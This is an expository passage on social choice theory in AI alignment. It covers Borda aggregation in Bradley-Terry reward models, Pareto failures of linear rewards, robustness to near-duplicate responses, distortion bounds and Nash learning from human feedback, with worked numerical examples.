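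In simulations with random errors, the results were much better than the worst-case guarantee, and the simpler procedure did almost as well as the new one. The new procedure's advantage was larger when the errors were adversarial.

Boehmer and colleagues also tested a version based on the 2024 language model GPT-4o, using three sets of drug reviews and one public consultation on improving a city. Its mean ratings were between 3.4 and 3.9, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for four simpler methods. To test proportionality, they sampled 100 alternative statements for each dataset and counted how many revealed a violation of the exact criterion. The new method had the lowest share on every dataset, with a range of 5–19% compared with 13–68% for the others.

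The ratings in these tests came from a second, more elaborate set of GPT-4o predictions, not from the people themselves. The two sets of predictions had a relatively low correlation, so at least one of them must often be wrong. If η were 2 on the six-point scale, people who would all rate some statement at 6 could end up with statements they rate at 2, and the guarantee would be nearly worthless. Asking even a sample of participants to rate the final statements would give a much better estimate of η.

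## Pareto failures of a single reward model trained on pooled feedback

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers pool everyone's comparisons in one dataset instead of learning each group's preferences separately. They fit a single reward to this dataset with the Bradley-Terry model, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. If people disagree, the fitted reward is a compromise between their preferences.

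### The Borda rule inside the reward model

Halpern and colleagues explain that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by *Borda score* if the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give every response its own score. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random response from the pool used for comparisons.

Let P(y over z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, let r be the fitted reward, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The proof has three steps:

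1. At the best fit, changing r(y) slightly can't improve it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z equals the average of P(y over z), which is y's Borda score.
2. Define f(t) as the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. Step 1 then says that the Borda score of y is f(r(y)).
3. The function f is the same for every response and always increasing, so a higher Borda score means a higher reward.

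For example, suppose 60% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of its comparisons with both Y and Z. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, an average of 70%. The fitted rewards are about 1.55 for Y, 1.24 for X and 0 for Z, so Y comes first although most people prefer X. The same effect put the wrong option first in Xing's example with inattentive evaluators.

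Whether that is a fault is debatable, since Borda favours responses that few people dislike. If everyone prefers y to z, then y beats z, and y beats any third response at least as often as z does, so y has the higher Borda score. The pooled reward therefore obeys the Pareto principle when data is unlimited and the model can score each response independently.

### How a linear reward reverses a unanimous preference

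Real reward models have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they can't give each response an independent score. A simple reward model scores each response by a weighted sum of its features, like the group utilities that Zhong and colleagues learn. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a reward can rank response y below response z even if everyone prefers y. This can happen even when each person's preferences also come from a weighted sum of the features and the developer knows everyone's complete ranking.

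Their construction has three responses a, b and c, each with a near-copy. Here is a version with specific numbers, in which 60% of people weight the two features by (1, 4) and the other 40% by (−1, 0):

| Response | Features | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.53 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.31 |
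| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the fitted reward ranks c higher. Of the 15 pairs of responses, 12 compare different letters, and those pairs mostly determine the fit. The majority wins each of them by 60 to 40, which calls for roughly equal steps from c to b to a. The first feature supplies these steps almost by itself, so it gets a weight of about 0.22 and the second gets only 0.09. But the second feature is what makes c′ better than c for the majority. (The published proof gives the majority weights of (1, 1), which would put c above c′. A large enough weight on the second feature corrects this.)

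More data doesn't help, because the error comes from the form of the reward and the way the fit trades off comparisons. Ten times as many people in the same proportions would produce exactly the same reward. Ge and colleagues' theorem covers Bradley-Terry training and a wide class of other methods that minimise a convex penalty for disagreeing with people's choices.

The failure comes from fitting a restricted reward to the pooled comparisons instead of adding up people's utilities. A linear reward can still rank c′ above c correctly. If the developer knew each group's weights and averaged them by group size, the result would be (0.2, 2.4), which ranks c′ higher by 0.10. Any other sum of the groups' utilities with positive weights on both would also rank c′ higher, as the strong Pareto principle requires.

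Ge and colleagues propose a repair based on the Copeland rule, which counts how many other responses each one beats by majority vote. Their method fills the ranking from the top, at each position placing the highest-count response for which some linear reward could produce the ranking so far and still respect every unanimous preference. The unanimity condition is essential because they prove that no linear method that uses only majority preferences can satisfy the Pareto principle. The method works only if some linear reward respects all unanimous preferences, which they guarantee by assuming that each person's ranking comes from a linear reward.

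### Do richer models or better data help?

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the failure can persist even with a more flexible reward model. It persists for polynomials of any fixed degree, with only two features and three people, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters have a suitable upper limit. In these proofs, they fix the model first and then construct responses on which it fails. For a given list of responses, a sufficiently flexible model could still give each one its own score and recover the Borda ranking. They conjecture that deeper networks fail too.

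They explain the failure as the effect of limiting the size of the reward model's weights. Suppose a single person prefers c to b, the two responses have nearly the same features, and the weight vector has a fixed length. Comparisons between responses with very different features affect the fit much more, so training sets the weights mainly to fit those comparisons and may rank b above c. With several people, disagreements have a similar effect even without an explicit limit, because they penalise large weights in either direction.

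This suggests changing the comparisons instead of the model. Each comparison can be represented by the difference between the two responses' features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if these differences all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two people have different preferences, then the best linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about pairs that nobody compared.

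The proof relies on rotating the reward's weights without changing their length. With such balanced data, a rotation that aligns the weights better with a person's own also improves the fit to that person's choices. If the reward reversed a unanimous preference, rotating its weights towards the preferred direction would align them better with everyone's, so the reward couldn't have been the best fit.

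Covering all directions equally isn't enough if the differences vary in length. Developers can rescale the differences to equal length, but equal coverage may require reweighting or new comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy's work is theoretical, so it gives no violation rates for real data. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that balanced data doesn't guarantee agreement with majorities, and they doubt that it should. If two groups' preferences point in different directions, always following the majority would make the reward jump from one group's weights to the other's as their shares crossed 50%.

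*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) takes a third approach, adding a separate correction to each response's linear score. It uses linear programming to find the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference, along with the majority preferences that remain after removing cycles. The linear program always has a solution, even if nobody's ranking is linear. But the corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so a deployed reward model would have to use the linear part alone. A second program therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong.

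They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. In each case, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions with 2,000 statements, described each statement by 768 features, and measured how often the linear part reversed a preference:

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversals |
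|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| With the added penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

So the Pareto failure also occurs outside artificial examples, although it was uncommon here, and the second program removed about four-fifths of it. Nasipuri and colleagues calculated these rates on the same preferences they used to fit the rewards. With 768 adjustable weights, a good fit to 2,000 statements may not carry over to new ones, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the methods would do on responses outside the dataset.

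### Near-duplicate answers

The Borda score of a response depends on the other responses in the pool. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose the language model also produces three paraphrases of Y, and people are evenly split between the four versions. X still wins 60% of its comparisons. Each version of Y now wins only 58%, because its comparisons with the other versions pull its average towards 50%. The fitted rewards become about 2.50 for X and 2.43 for each version of Y, so X now ranks first although nobody's opinion has changed.

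Language models often generate many versions of the same answer, and the number of versions reflects how the developer sampled them more than what people want. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, formalise the stability that a reward should have. For every δ above zero, there must be a distance such that adding a response within that distance of an existing one has two effects:

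- The new response and the existing one get rewards within δ of each other.
- No other reward, nor that of the existing response, changes by more than δ.

The distance may depend on δ but not on the list of responses. This is a continuity requirement for the menu, whereas the earlier continuity tests concerned errors in the utilities. Standard Bradley-Terry training does not meet this requirement.

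Their repair weights each response by the share of possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the pool. It then weights each comparison by the product of the two responses' weights. If X, Y and Z originally represent equally large regions, the four versions of Y share the weight that Y had alone, and Y comes first again. They prove that this method, with a small penalty on large rewards, meets the requirement as long as similar responses have similar win rates. In an experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates affected standard training significantly more than weighted training.

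The guarantee depends on how the developer measures distance. If two answers share most of their words but one contains a crucial "not", a measure based on shared words could put them close together, and the weighting would then treat them as near-duplicates. The theorem's assumption would also fail, because their win rates would differ sharply.

### Small reward gaps and strong optimisation

After fitting the reward, developers train the language model to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If π₀(y) is the original probability of response y and π(y) is the new one, the objective is

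Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

As before, a larger β means stronger optimisation. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective, so r(y) − (1/β) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every response. This gives the formula from earlier: π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(β·r(y)), and therefore

π(y)/π(z) = (π₀(y)/π₀(z)) · exp(β(r(y) − r(z))).

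Suppose X, Y and Z start out equally likely and have rewards of 1.24, 1.55 and 0. At β = 1, the trained model gives Y 51% of the time, X 38% and Z 11%. At β = 10, it gives Y more than 95% of the time and X less than 5%, although 60% of people like X best.

When the three paraphrases of Y are added and all six responses start out equally likely, X leads each version of Y by only about 0.08. At β = 100, optimisation is strong enough that this accident of sampling reverses the model's behaviour. The model is nearly 500 times as likely to give X as all four versions of Y together, whereas without the paraphrases it would almost always give Y.

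In general, if every reward is off by at most η, the odds between two responses can be off by a factor of exp(2βη). To keep the odds within a factor of two of their correct value at β = 100, η must be below about 0.0035. The loss in the training objective is still at most 2η, but as with the utilitarian average, one group can lose a lot even when the overall loss is small.

Milder optimisation doesn't protect everyone either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that chooses between two responses with the probabilities predicted by the fitted reward. If utilities are linear in the features and the training questions are representative, pooled training gives each person the same expected utility as letting a random annotator choose the response to each question. This equivalence holds on average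 over all questions, so the model can still get a particular comparison wrong even when everyone agrees on it.

One study fitted preferences for 2,387 annotators who had compared language model responses. In calculations based on those preferences, pooled training left some annotators worse off than if the system had chosen between responses by coin flip. A rule that set a minimum level of utility for everyone avoided this but lowered average utility.

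### How much average welfare comparisons can hide

Even a developer who cares only about average utility can't always find the best response from pooled comparisons. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and a person prefers x to y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))), where κ measures how closely choices follow utilities. Suppose also that κ = 10, that about 4.8% of people value response R at 1 and everything else at 0, and that the others value R at 0 and everything else at 0.01.

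R's average utility is about 0.048, five times the average of any other response. But every comparison comes out 50–50, because the minority almost always picks R and the majority leans slightly against it. If each person answers only one question, no method can distinguish R from the other responses, however many people take part.

The *distortion* of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, generalise the example to show that with one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

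(κ/2) · (1 + exp(−κ)) / (1 − exp(−κ)).

This is close to κ/2 when κ is large and approaches 1 as κ goes to zero. Noisier choices are more informative here, given enough of them, because how often people pick an option then reflects how strongly they prefer it. At κ = 5, the formula gives the limit that Brodkey and colleagues' system faced within each group, about 40% of the best average.

Gölz and colleagues proved an upper bound on distortion that grows with κ² for Borda, and hence for pooled training with free scores and no limit on optimisation. Halpern and colleagues quote that bound in their survey, but *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) had already improved it for complete rankings that follow a standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model. The newer bound is exactly twice the formula above. At κ = 10, it guarantees at least a tenth of the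 best average utility, compared with a twenty-fifth under the older bound. When κ is large, the newer bound can't be improved much, because Borda's distortion is at least about κ.

Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for the Copeland rule. This matters because some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which turns Borda into Copeland. Rules that use only people's first choices do much worse when there are many responses.

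These guarantees disappear if the trained model must stay close to its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show this with three responses, which can be illustrated at κ = 10:

| Response | Utility to 99.98% of people | Utility to 0.02% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |

Response 3 nearly always beats the other two, but response 2 beats it slightly more often than response 1 does, because the tiny minority strongly prefers response 2. So if nearly all the comparisons involve response 3, response 2 gets a higher reward than response 1. This matters when the original model almost never gives response 3 and the penalty prevents a large increase, because the trained model must then mostly give one of the other two. With strong optimisation it gives response 2, even though response 1 has 500 times the average utility. In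 the worst case, this ratio grows exponentially with κ, and it has no upper limit if the developer can sample pairs in an arbitrary pattern.

### Optimising preferences without a reward

*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this failure by not using a reward model. It looks for a policy whose responses, on average, people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy the developer allows. Such a policy always exists if it can randomise, even when majority preferences form a cycle.

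Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion exactly matches the lower bound for all methods, however the developer samples the comparisons and however close the model must stay to its original behaviour. The proof compares the chosen policy with the one that has the highest average utility. The chosen policy must win at least half of those comparisons, and under the Bradley-Terry model it can't do so if its average utility is too far below the other's. At κ = 10, the method guarantees at least a fifth of the best average utility. In the example with three responses, it favours response 1 over response 2 because most people do.

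It also respects unanimity if it has the exact win rates and no penalty for changing behaviour. If everyone prefers y to z, under the Bradley-Terry model y has a higher win rate than z against every opponent. A policy that sometimes gave z would lose to one that gave y instead, so the chosen policy never gives z.

But the method fails the continuity test. If X and Y are the only responses and 51% of people prefer X, it always gives X. If that share is misestimated at 49%, it always gives Y. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicate responses can also change its choice, however close they are to the originals. Penalising departures from the original model makes such changes more gradual.

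To do better than these limits, a developer needs to know more than which response won each comparison. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population under mild assumptions about how preferences depend on the features, as long as the dataset records which answers came from the same person. The developer could then maximise any welfare function, including ones that prioritise the worst-off.
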